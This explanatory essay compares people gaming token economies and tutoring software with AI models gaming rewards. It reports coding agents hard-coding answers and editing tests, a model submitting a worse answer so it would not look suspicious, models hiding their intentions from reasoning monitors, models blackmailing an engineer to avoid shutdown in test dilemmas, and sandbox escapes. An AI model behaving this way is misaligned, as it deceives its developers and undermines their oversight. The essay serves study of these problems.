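Most recent cases come from coding agents, models that write and run software with little supervision. Automatic tests usually score their work by running the program and comparing its output with the right answer. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, says current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well. Some write the expected answers into a program, train on the test questions or play down problems in their work.

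*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases from developers and outside evaluators. In 2025, researchers found advanced models writing in their reasoning that they intended to cheat on coding tasks. In June 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run on the same set-up. That result depends partly on how well METR could detect cheating, so a model with a lower figure might only have been harder to catch.

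In April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A patient who wants to keep pretending to make her bed has the same reason to avoid making it look too neat.

### Three routes compared

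Tampering with the score is a rough counterpart to stealing tokens. Redwood Research trained two models on coding tasks, rewarding every solution that passed the tests, and both learned to change the test files. But when a patient steals a token, the chart still shows the bed as unmade, whereas a model that changes the tests also creates a record of success. A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that the model had become a better programmer. The Chicago teachers are a closer parallel because they also falsified the scores.

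A program that contains the expected answers is more like a false report. It passes the tests but fails on any question they omit, so developers hold some tests back, much as staff might check beds at random. The arithmetic is also similar. Suppose a solution that passes earns one point, and an honest attempt passes with probability *h*. Cheating always passes the visible tests, but a hidden check detects it with probability *p*, and the model then loses the point and *f* more. Cheating earns 1 − *p*(1 + *f*) on average, so honest work scores better only if *p*(1 + *f*) exceeds 1 − *h*.

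If a model can solve a problem 30 per cent of the time, checks without a penalty must catch more than 70 per cent of cheating attempts to deter cheating. A one-point penalty lowers that threshold to 35 per cent. If the model can solve the problem 90 per cent of the time, checks need to catch only slightly more than 10 per cent, even without a penalty. Training therefore encourages cheating most on problems the model usually fails, especially impossible ones, because honest attempts at those are never rewarded.

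When people score a model's answers, it can learn to please them. *Reinforcement Learning 101*, a newsletter article, describes a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become too agreeable, flattering users and endorsing wrong answers. The pupils in California who smiled at their teachers also got better treatment by being pleasant, but they did so selectively, to change what the teachers would do next. A model can raise its score by matching preferences that raters already have, which is closer to what the long-stay patients did when they looked ill for a psychiatrist. If a fixed program predicts the ratings, the model cannot condition its grader, because nothing it writes changes that program.

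In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model without a human rater, using scores the model gave its own answers, and repeated this 60 times. The runs ended very differently, but in at least one the model began stating that its draft was complete and worth full marks. Zhong calls it a toy project, but it shows that a model can learn to write for a lenient grader even though nobody rewarded the grader for leniency.

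### Where the comparison breaks down

Prisoners at Draper wanted cigarettes before the points scheme began and would have kept wanting them after it ended. Training a model requires no such existing desire, because the score changes the model directly. The model therefore cannot ignore the score the way the eight unresponsive women at Anna ignored their tokens. The nearest equivalent is a task on which every attempt gets the same score, which leaves many training methods with no behavior to strengthen.

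Training can therefore create a tendency to game as well as let an existing one show. This happens to people too, since a patient may learn to cover her bed without planning to cheat. But she comes to the ward with decades of other habits, and the tokens affect only part of her life, whereas scored training can shape much of what a model does.

A model may also game a score without representing the score. The robot, for example, only had to repeat hand positions that people had preferred. Højmark and colleagues use the term reward-seeking only for a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A coding model that has learned one trick for skipping hard tests games the score but need not be a reward-seeker. A reward-seeker that believes the grader rewards honest work may never cheat.

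Good behaviour in training doesn't show whether a model is pursuing reward or the goal its developer intended. In one experiment, an agent in a video game earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin, but the two behaviours looked the same until the researchers moved the coin.

Developers can copy a model, give each copy different training and compare the results, whereas Ayllon and Azrin had to run their phases one after another on women in a hospital who remembered the earlier ones. Developers can also go back to a copy saved before a problem appeared, which no hospital can do with a patient.

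Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was taking a grader into account in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed the internal pattern associated with the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training score fell, so some of its score had depended on that pattern.

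Inspection works better with more access. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise in which four teams investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit its raters' biases and conceal that it was doing so. Three teams discovered the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. Staff on a ward are in the fourth team's position, since they can ask a patient why she made her bed but cannot examine her brain to check her answer.

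These advantages mean that AI developers could go beyond behaviour-only control, though much of what they do is still limited to it. For example, if a test scores only whether a program works, training rewards any method of passing the test.

### Whether later training sides with the grader

To find out whether training produces reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. They wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and company style guides, that presented an invented fact as true. They then trained a copy of the model on these documents until it answered as if the fact were real. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognised a test.

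One belief on its own would prove little. A model that learns that its grader likes single quotation marks in code might use them to please the grader, or might infer that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another party. One copy learned that the grader wanted single quotation marks and OpenAI's leaders wanted double ones, and another copy learned the reverse. If *R* is the rate of single quotation marks, the measure is

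*R*(grader wants single, leaders want double) − *R*(grader wants double, leaders want single).

A model that always sides with the grader scores 1, one that always sides with the leaders scores −1, and one that ignores both scores about 0. The researchers converted the rates to log-odds to compare habits with different starting rates. The documents described only what each party preferred, so the model could not imitate other models in them.

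They tested the method on three models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leaders, respectively. The method mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tests.

They then applied it to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each version and gave them 14 kinds of coding task. Averaged over the tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any authority. The rise was clear on some tasks and small or uncertain on others.

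Another test concerned honesty, which matters more than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, and it could finish its work only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
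| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the model had also learned that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite. The late version had broken its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, and believing that the grader rewarded finishing did not make it more dishonest, but believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its word. This suggests that a good grader can produce honest behaviour, but the model's honesty then depends on what it expects the grader to reward, much as a patient's tidiness might depend on whether she expects an inspection. A second test, which involved falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

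The two models Redwood Research had trained to cheat also became more sensitive to the grader. On short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one and from 2 to 15 for the other. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, which suggests that the models had also learned something more general.

All the evidence of a rise during ordinary training comes from one run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short. Retraining on false documents could also change a model in unintended ways. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, whose makers had published versions from before and after this kind of training. vigji did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too different to produce it, or the method may have failed.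 Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make the method reliable and warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. Training can probably increase reward-seeking, but nobody yet knows how often it does.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning works on models somewhat as selection works on animals. Behaviour that scores well becomes more common, and several groups have used the mathematics of evolution to predict which behaviour will spread.

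The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simplified formula for how training strengthens a behaviour. If the behaviour appears in a fraction *π* of attempts, and those attempts score *A* better than average, each round of training strengthens it by *k* × *π* × *A*, where *k* depends on the training method. If two behaviours have the same *A*, one that starts in half of all attempts gains 50 times as much from the first round as one that starts in a hundredth. A cheat that a model never tries can't earn a reward, however well it would score. Beam's developers predicted the effects of reinforcement learning more accurately when they combined how common a behaviour was beforehand with its score advantage.

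*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, with which biologists separate two causes of change in a population's average trait: selection, in which individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring, and transmission, in which offspring differ from their parents. The researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and tracked features of its internal activity, holding the features' values fixed during training to isolate selection. A feature's initial correlation with scores predicted the direction in which its average would change, but not exactly how far. A trait can therefore spread because it accompanies successful behaviour, even if it doesn't contribute to the success.

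In December 2026, Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper offers a general framework for measuring these pressures and testing arguments so far made mostly in words. It aims to identify which parts of training make undesirable traits more common, so that developers can change the cause rather than suppress the result. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

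Training on more varied tasks can favor reward-seeking over task-specific tricks. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 scored attempts. If they all use one kind of task, a trick specific to that task can earn a reward every time. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 kinds of task, each such trick is useful in only 100 attempts, but working out what the grader rewards is useful in all 10,000. Similarly, in *Physics of RL*, an earlier mathematical model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its initial frequency requires the developer to multiply the variety by roughly the same factor to get the same result.

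Doing what the user asked is also useful across all 100 kinds of task, provided the graders reward it. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the graders reward something other than what the user asked for, such as when a test accepts a program that doesn't work. Varied training with accurate graders could therefore strengthen honest work as much as reward-seeking. But accurate grading doesn't penalize reward-seeking either, since a reward-seeker gets the same marks.

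The framework is a theory with some experimental support, and it does not measure how much a particular product seeks reward. The human equivalent of the reward-seeking it describes would be a prisoner who moves between ten programmes and learns to study the staff, because the chores change but someone always awards points.

### When gaming spreads to other behaviour

A patient who fakes making her bed may be honest about everything else. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) tests whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks goes on to misbehave in other ways. The researchers, at Anthropic, gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from the company's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

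The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers used it as a coding agent on the project's own software, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work. Nobody had trained it to do these things. One explanation is that a model learns from human writing, in which people who knowingly cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways. Rewarding the model for cheating may then strengthen a generally untrustworthy character as well as the cheating itself.

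The experiment shows that training on realistic tasks can have this result, but not how often ordinary training does, because the researchers had made cheating easier to learn by describing it beforehand. Ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers in conversation, left the model well behaved in conversation but not when it worked as an agent.

Three measures limited the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour. Preventing the cheating stopped the spread, and more varied safety training reduced it. The most surprising measure, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to much other misbehaviour. Similarly, a patient who takes tokens from a jar marked "help yourself" is not stealing, and nobody would expect her to start stealing as a result.

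Højmark and colleagues regard inoculation as a partial remedy, because later work found that it can still lead to undesirable behaviour. It also leaves the developer with a model that cheats on tests. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* goes further and proposes deliberately giving models a harmless motivation to seek reward, so that if flawed training encourages cheating, it strengthens this motivation rather than a more dangerous one.

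Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving a model with such preferences the reward it seeks, and withholding it only if someone catches the model doing something dangerous. This is nearly the reverse of a token economy. The women at Anna stopped working when they received tokens whether or not they worked, a bad result for a hospital that wanted the work done. Redwood Research hopes that a model whose other aims are good would keep working and have less reason to cheat. That depends on the model having good aims, and the threat to withhold reward has the usual weakness that it covers only what the developer notices.

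### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for cheating. In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested what happens when developers penalise a model for writing about taking a shortcut.

During training, Baker and colleagues had a second model read a coding model's reasoning, and they lowered the coding model's score when the second model found an intention to cheat. The coding model then rarely wrote openly about cheating, but it kept cheating and learned to hide its intentions. Someone who monitored only its reasoning would have thought its behavior had greatly improved. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to put strong training pressure on what models write in their reasoning.

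The penalty had made the reasoning a less reliable guide to behaviour. Similarly, some of the children who lost tokens for admitting that they had not played with a toy began to claim falsely that they had.

Rewarding honest reports separately, the remedy used with children, is harder to apply to AI models. To reward a model for admitting to a shortcut, a developer must know when it took one, which requires some evidence other than its reasoning. A small amount of training on the reasoning did reduce cheating, but leaving the reasoning alone preserves a useful way to detect cheating. Baker and colleagues found that a monitor with access to the reasoning could catch far more cheating than one with access only to the model's actions.

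### Teaching reasons

Developers can also train a model on examples of good behaviour. Risley and Hart trained children to match their deeds to their words, but such training often failed to extend to new cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with Claude. In invented dilemmas, earlier versions of Claude had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

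The researchers first used Claude to generate tens of thousands of dilemmas like those in the tests, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well. Misbehaviour in the tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then trained it on responses to the same kind of dilemma that also discussed the model's values and explained its choice, which reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent. The model had refused to misbehave in both sets of examples, so the explanations probably made the difference.

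A third set of examples, less like the tests, showed a user facing an ethical problem and the model giving advice guided by Anthropic's published statement of how Claude should behave. About 3 million tokens of this text worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas with reasons, and did better in a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the statement, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent.

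Training a model on cases that resemble a test can also make the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. A company that relied on the blackmail test would have thought both models equally safe. This resembles a school preparing pupils for last year's exam questions, although the researchers recognised the problem and stopped training on such cases.

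The study shows that good behaviour can extend well beyond the examples, but not that reasons prevent gaming. Blackmail in an invented dilemma is different from cheating on a scored test, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where the training rewards cheating. Preventing that requires training to reward the behaviour that the reasons support. Staff on a ward could explain well why making one's bed matters and still teach patients to cover an unmade bed with a blanket, if they rewarded how the bed looked from the doorway.

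### Whether training removes gaming or hides it

There is a good case for optimism. When a model cheats often in training, its developers have many chances to notice. If they find that it alters its tests, they can lock the test files, return to an earlier copy and train it again. The versions of o3 that sided with the grader had not yet had safety training, so their behavior is weak evidence of how finished products behave. OpenAI has found evidence that rewarding honesty, openness to correction and similar traits in realistic conversations can improve a model's behavior more broadly. Anthropic has had Claude train models to do better on public tests for deception, flattery and other failures, which could make such repairs much faster.

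The pessimistic case is that training removes only the gaming that somebody detects. A check on scores would miss what Anthropic's model did when it made its answer worse to avoid suspicion. Højmark and colleagues also found models that recognised tests of reward-seeking. One sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward that, so its good result came from reward-seeking.

A calculation shows when each side would be right. Suppose a model does honest work in 80 per cent of attempts, cheats crudely in 15 per cent and cheats subtly in 5 per cent. Honest attempts succeed half the time. Checks catch 90 per cent of the crude cheats but only 10 per cent of the subtle ones, and undetected cheats earn full marks. Suppose also that each round of training makes each kind of behaviour more or less common in proportion to how often it earned a reward.

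| Rounds of training | Crude cheating | Subtle cheating | All cheating | Cheating that the checks catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 9.8% | 13.0% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 16.7% | 17.4% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 26.7% | 26.8% | 2.8% |

The developer sees cheating fall from 14 per cent to under 3 per cent, while the true rate rises from 20 to 27 per cent. If the checks caught 60 per cent of the subtle cheats instead, total cheating would fall to about 3 per cent after three rounds, as the optimists expect. The outcome depends on whether subtle cheating earns more reward than honest work, so better teaching also helps. A model that could solve 95 per cent of the problems honestly would gain nothing from a cheat that works only 90 per cent of the time.

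Real training is more complicated because developers change their checks as they learn and a model can find new ways to cheat. But the example shows why a fall in detected cases can't settle the argument. That takes evidence that played no part in the training, like the results Chicago got when it retested suspicious classes under supervision. For a model, the evidence could come from a careful human review of a random sample of its work, or from an inspection of its internal activity that the developer never uses to score it in training.

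Evidence kept out of training can still lose some of its value if it is used to choose which model to release. A company that trains ten models and releases the one that looks most honest in the final inspection may pick one that is good at passing inspections. Choosing among ten models selects for this skill far less strongly than thousands of rounds of training would, so the inspection should still be informative, but the company would learn more from a further check that had no influence on which model it released.

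## Whether more capable subjects game more

The effect of ability on gaming depends on which abilities improve and whether they help the subject avoid detection. A subject who is good at finding loopholes should be able to get more out of a scheme that rewards only recorded behaviour. That is a reason to expect more gaming as subjects become more capable, which is worrying because AI models improve every few months. But a pupil who is clever enough to fake a worksheet can often do the worksheet too, so she has less reason to fake it.

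### Skill at the work and skill at gaming

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents an economic theory of employees who divide their effort among several tasks. The theory can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has good measures of output and its employees respond strongly to incentives, because paying for one task can draw effort away from others that matter as much. The much simpler calculation below treats gaming as one of the tasks on which a subject can spend effort.

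Suppose a subject does an amount *e* of honest work and an amount *g* of gaming. The measure can't tell them apart, so it records *e* + *g* and pays *b* for each unit. Honest work costs the subject *e*²/(2*a*) in effort and gaming costs *g*²/(2*k*), where *a* is skill at the work and *k* is skill at gaming. The squares mean that each extra unit takes more effort than the last. The subject chooses *e* and *g* to make this as large as possible:

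*b*(*e* + *g*) − *e*²/(2*a*) − *g*²/(2*k*)

The subject gains by doing more honest work until the effort required for the next unit equals the pay for it. That effort is *e*/*a* and the pay is *b*, so the subject stops at *e* = *ab*. By the same reasoning, the best amount of gaming is *g* = *kb*. Gaming therefore makes up *k*/(*a* + *k*) of the measure. The pay rate cancels out, so higher pay increases honest work and gaming in the same proportion.

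The table shows four subjects who each earn one token per unit.

| Subject | Skill at the work (*a*) | Skill at gaming (*k*) | Honest work | Gaming | Gaming's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subject | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Ten times better at gaming | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Ten times better at both | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Ten times worse at the work | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |

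A subject who is ten times better at everything gets no larger a share of the measure from gaming than an ordinary subject does, but games ten times as much in total. The share matters most to a controller who wants to know how far to trust the records, while the total matters more if each act of gaming does damage, as when software salespeople gave customers unnecessary discounts. The last row shows that a weak subject may rely on gaming as heavily as a skilled gamer does, because honest work earns the weak subject so little.

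If each unit of gaming also carries an expected penalty of *q*, the best amount falls to *k*(*b* − *q*), and to zero once *q* reaches *b*. Suppose staff catch 40 per cent of gaming and fine the subject two tokens a unit, so that *q* is 0.8. The subject in the second row then cuts her gaming from one unit to 0.2. If she learns to hide it so well that staff catch only 10 per cent, *q* drops to 0.2 and she does 0.8 units. A more able subject can therefore game more because she is better at hiding it, even if she finds gaming no easier to do.

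The penalty can also represent a dislike of cheating. If a subject's discomfort at cheating would outweigh the value of the token, she won't game the system, however good she would be at it.

In the model so far, gaming has not interfered with honest work. In practice the two often compete for the same hours, as tasks do in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. Adding *eg*/2 to the subject's costs makes each kind of effort harder the more she does of the other. If *a* and *b* are both 1, raising *k* from 0.1 to 1 now cuts honest work by almost a third, from 0.97 to 0.67 units, while the measure rises by 30 per cent, from 1.03 to 1.33.

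### Students who game tutoring software

Some of the best evidence on whether more able people game more comes from software that teaches mathematics. The program sets a problem, corrects each answer and offers hints, and the student has to get every step right to move on. Some students get through without learning the mathematics, by clicking through the hints until the program gives them the answer or by entering 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn until it accepts one. *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* estimates that between 10 and 40 per cent of students do this at least some of the time, depending on the software.

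In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied 70 students aged about 12 to 14 during a short unit on drawing scatterplots. Observers watched each student for 20 seconds at a time, in an order set beforehand. They pretended to look at someone else so that students would not behave better because they were being watched. They saw 17 of the 70 gaming at least once. The students took a test before and after using the tutoring software.

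| Students | Number | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% |
| Never seen gaming, and weak at the start | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| Often seen gaming | 8 | 8% | 44% |

The 24 weak students in the second row are also among the 53 in the first. All eight frequent gamers had started with scores of 17 per cent or less. We would expect the opposite if gaming mainly required ability, but the result fits the last row of the earlier table. Anyone can type 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the students probably differed much more in skill at mathematics than in skill at gaming. But 24 equally weak students were never seen gaming, so weakness alone was not enough to make students game.

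The frequent gamers learned less than the equally weak students who were not seen gaming, but they still gained 36 percentage points. There were only eight frequent gamers, and a difference this large between the groups would occur by chance about one time in ten. Some of the other students had probably gamed unseen. The observers watched each student about eight times, and a student who games a tenth of the time has a 43 per cent chance of never being seen gaming in eight random observations. Counting such students as non-gamers would tend to make gaming look less harmful than it was.

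Talking to neighbours about other things had a much weaker link with learning than gaming did. One possible reason is that a student who chats still has to solve the hard step afterwards, while a student who games the system skips it.

### Why students do it and what it costs them

Baker's group first suspected that students gamed because they cared about performing well rather than learning, or because they were anxious. Baker, Roll and colleagues tested both explanations with a questionnaire given to 102 students in *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?* and found no sign of either. Students who wanted to perform well worked more slowly and made fewer errors. Students whose gaming harmed their learning tended to dislike computers and the tutoring program, although the correlations were weak, at about −0.2.

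Baker and colleagues suggest that some students may game so that they can avoid working with a computer they dislike without the teacher noticing. If so, their gaming is also passive resistance. It would be hard to spot, because students who game a lesson keep advancing through it, unlike those who openly refuse to work.

Gaming did not harm every student who did it. A computer program that analysed the students' actions separated gamers who learned little from gamers who learned normally, which human observers had not been able to do. The gamers who learned little tended to game the hardest steps. A student who games only steps she has already mastered may be saving time sensibly, although the program would count those steps as work either way.

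Students can also get better at gaming without getting better at mathematics. In *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues saw students teaching each other new methods. Students in 2004 gamed 88 per cent more often than students from the same schools in 2003, but a smaller proportion of the 2004 gamers learned poorly. Sharing methods could help explain such an increase, but so could ordinary differences between the two groups.

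Students who gamed one lesson more often also tended to game another more, but the correlation was weak, at 0.22. The design of a lesson seems to matter more than the student's character. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which lesson features such as confusing toolbars and abstract hints accounted for up to 56 per cent of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as student traits such as interest in mathematics did. Any student can game a lesson if the hint button soon gives away the answer, and an unclear lesson makes honest work harder for all of them.

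Zhang and colleagues also found that gaming can take thought. They asked ten university students to think aloud while using a chemistry program, and divided the records into 117 stretches of eight actions each. In the third of stretches that included gaming, students often spoke at greater length and were more likely to work through information and notice errors, but less likely to plan. The students had rated their own knowledge of the topic at 3.4 out of 5 on average, so people who know something about a topic also game. The study had too few students to show whether the better ones gamed more or less.

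### Catching the students

In *Gaming the System*, Baker recalls that when students in class were asked to stop gaming, they typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away. A colleague who brought students into a laboratory had told Baker that they stopped when asked. Based on the laboratory alone, gaming would have looked like a minor problem that was easy to fix.

Software can monitor students all the time, but Baker and colleagues found that a detector built for a scatterplot lesson did not work on a geometry lesson. In pairs of one harmful gamer and one student never seen gaming, it correctly distinguished the two 92 per cent of the time on the scatterplot lesson but only 55 per cent of the time on the geometry lesson, where chance would give 50 per cent. The observers had noticed no important difference in how students gamed the two lessons. A school that tested the detector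 only on the scatterplot lesson and then used it for the whole course would have trusted it far too much.

They also warned that penalising students whenever the software detected gaming would give them a reason to learn to game the detector. Such a penalty mainly deters students who can't avoid it. They advised making proper use of the software worthwhile for students, which means raising *a* as well as *q* in the earlier calculation. Clearer explanations of the hardest steps would do this, and would help honest students too.

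### Patients, prisoners and practice

In 1973, an American commission doubted whether tokens would suit a reformatory. It compared the people held there with patients in mental hospitals, where it called "manipulation for secondary gains" a less prominent problem, in a passage that Milan and colleagues quote. Secondary gains here are benefits that someone gets from appearing to respond to treatment, apart from the treatment's intended benefit.

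The commission may have been right about the average prisoner, but it probably underestimated patients. By then the Braginskys had published experiments in which long-stay patients presented themselves as ill or well according to what they stood to gain. The commission also said that nobody had paid enough attention to which rewards prisons could offer and how to schedule them. That is a separate problem from manipulation, and better planning could solve it.

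Prisoners' supposed talent for manipulation did not ruin the token economy at Draper, but staff inspected the work before awarding points. A hospital ward with looser checks might have had more gaming even if its patients were less skilled at it. To test the commission's view, researchers would need to run the same scheme with the same checks in a prison and a hospital.

Practice should make people better at gaming, but only if the scheme has loopholes to find. The long-stay men at Draper did no less of their work as the months passed, perhaps because inspections left them few ways to fake it. The managers of job-training agencies, who could choose when to report each trainee, learned to game one measure after another. The two cases differ in too many other ways to test the idea properly. A better test would follow newcomers through a scheme with a known loophole and record how their honest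 performance and their use of the loophole changed.

### When stronger AI models cheat more

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested whether more capable AI programs game more. They trained programs on simulated tasks, including traffic control, with deliberately flawed scores, and made some more capable than others, for example by giving them larger networks. The more capable programs often earned higher scores while doing worse at the real task. Sometimes performance on the real task dropped suddenly once programs passed a certain level of ability.

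In one simulation, cars joined a motorway from a side road and the program earned points for a high average speed. Larger programs learned to hold back the joining cars, which let the rest drive fast but left a few drivers waiting. A less capable program did not find this solution. Nothing in the training discouraged blocking the cars, so *q* was zero and there was no reason to expect more capable programs to show restraint.

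Recent language models have learned a good deal about what people want besides the score. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested whether models would ignore what people want in order to pass a test. They took programming tasks from two established benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the instructions. For example, if the instructions asked for a program that answers 4, the altered test might require 5. They told the models to follow the instructions and not to change the tests. A model could therefore pass only by cheating, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

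On tasks taken from large software projects, the more capable of the eight models generally cheated more. GPT-5, which performed best, cheated on 76 per cent of the tasks in which one test was wrong and on 54 per cent of those in which two tests contradicted each other. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was older and less capable.

This way of counting leaves out failed attempts. If two models both try to cheat on 60 per cent of the tasks, but one succeeds half the time and the other nine times out of ten, their recorded rates are 30 and 54 per cent. Some of the difference between weak and strong models may therefore come from skill at cheating rather than greater willingness to cheat. Either is a problem for anyone who relies on the tests, but the remedies differ, because training a model to be more honest addresses only its willingness.

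Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original task was easier. They suggest that a model has to understand a complicated project even to cheat on it. None of the impossible versions could be passed honestly, so a harder project made cheating more difficult without lowering the chance of honest success, which was already zero. On ordinary tasks, difficulty also lowers that chance, so it could still increase cheating.

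### Instructions can matter more than ability

Zhong and colleagues gave models short programming problems with contradictory tests. When they replaced loose instructions with strict ones, which told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 to 1 per cent and o3's fell from over 85 to 33 per cent. GPT-5 was no less capable under the strict instructions, so its high rate under the loose ones depended heavily on what it had been told.

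On the larger software projects, strict instructions helped much less. Zhong and colleagues then gave the models a way to report a faulty task and finish. GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, but the option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Without this option, a model that had noticed the contradiction had to keep working and receiving failure messages. A worker whose manager rejects every honest explanation may likewise eventually hand in whatever the manager will accept.

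Letting models submit several times, with feedback between attempts, raised their average success on the normal tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, but also raised cheating on the contradictory ones from 33 to 38 per cent. A developer might accept the extra cheating for the higher success rate if the tests were nearly always right, but not if many were faulty.

The models also cheated in different ways. Claude models mostly changed the tests, so making the tests read-only worked particularly well on them. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, some of which left the tests untouched. Closing one loophole is therefore less effective against a subject that can use several. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but it also made the models worse at the normal tasks.

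When other AI models reviewed the cheating solutions afterwards, they detected 86 to 89 per cent of them on the short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the larger projects. Some solutions came with plausible technical excuses that the reviewing model accepted. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the cheating model had meant to mislead anyone or had misunderstood the task. Either way, the excuses made the cheating harder to detect and so lowered its expected penalty.

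METR's June 2026 finding about GPT-5.6 Sol also fits the expectation that more capable subjects game more. In 2025, METR had reported that models such as o3 were cheating in increasingly sophisticated ways. In one case, a model interfered with the clock that a test used to measure its speed. Such cases show that better models can find methods that weaker ones might miss, but not that better models will cheat more often, since the company that trained a better model may also have made it less willing to cheat.

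### When newer models cheat less

Anthropic's 2026 models are the clearest exceptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview, from April, as the company's most capable model to date. But according to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on that document, the model cheated less than all its predecessors on impossible coding problems and on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. When told not to cheat on the screen-based tasks, it had a cheating rate of 3.8 per cent, compared with 31.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

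Mythos Preview still sometimes broke rules. It tried to get around restrictions on its network access to reach the internet in about one in 2,000 training episodes, and it succeeded in about one in 10,000 episodes. These rates are low, but a model that goes through millions of episodes would still succeed hundreds of times.

Later versions did not improve steadily. In one of Anthropic's tests, models work in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment they are not supposed to leave. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used login credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1 per cent.

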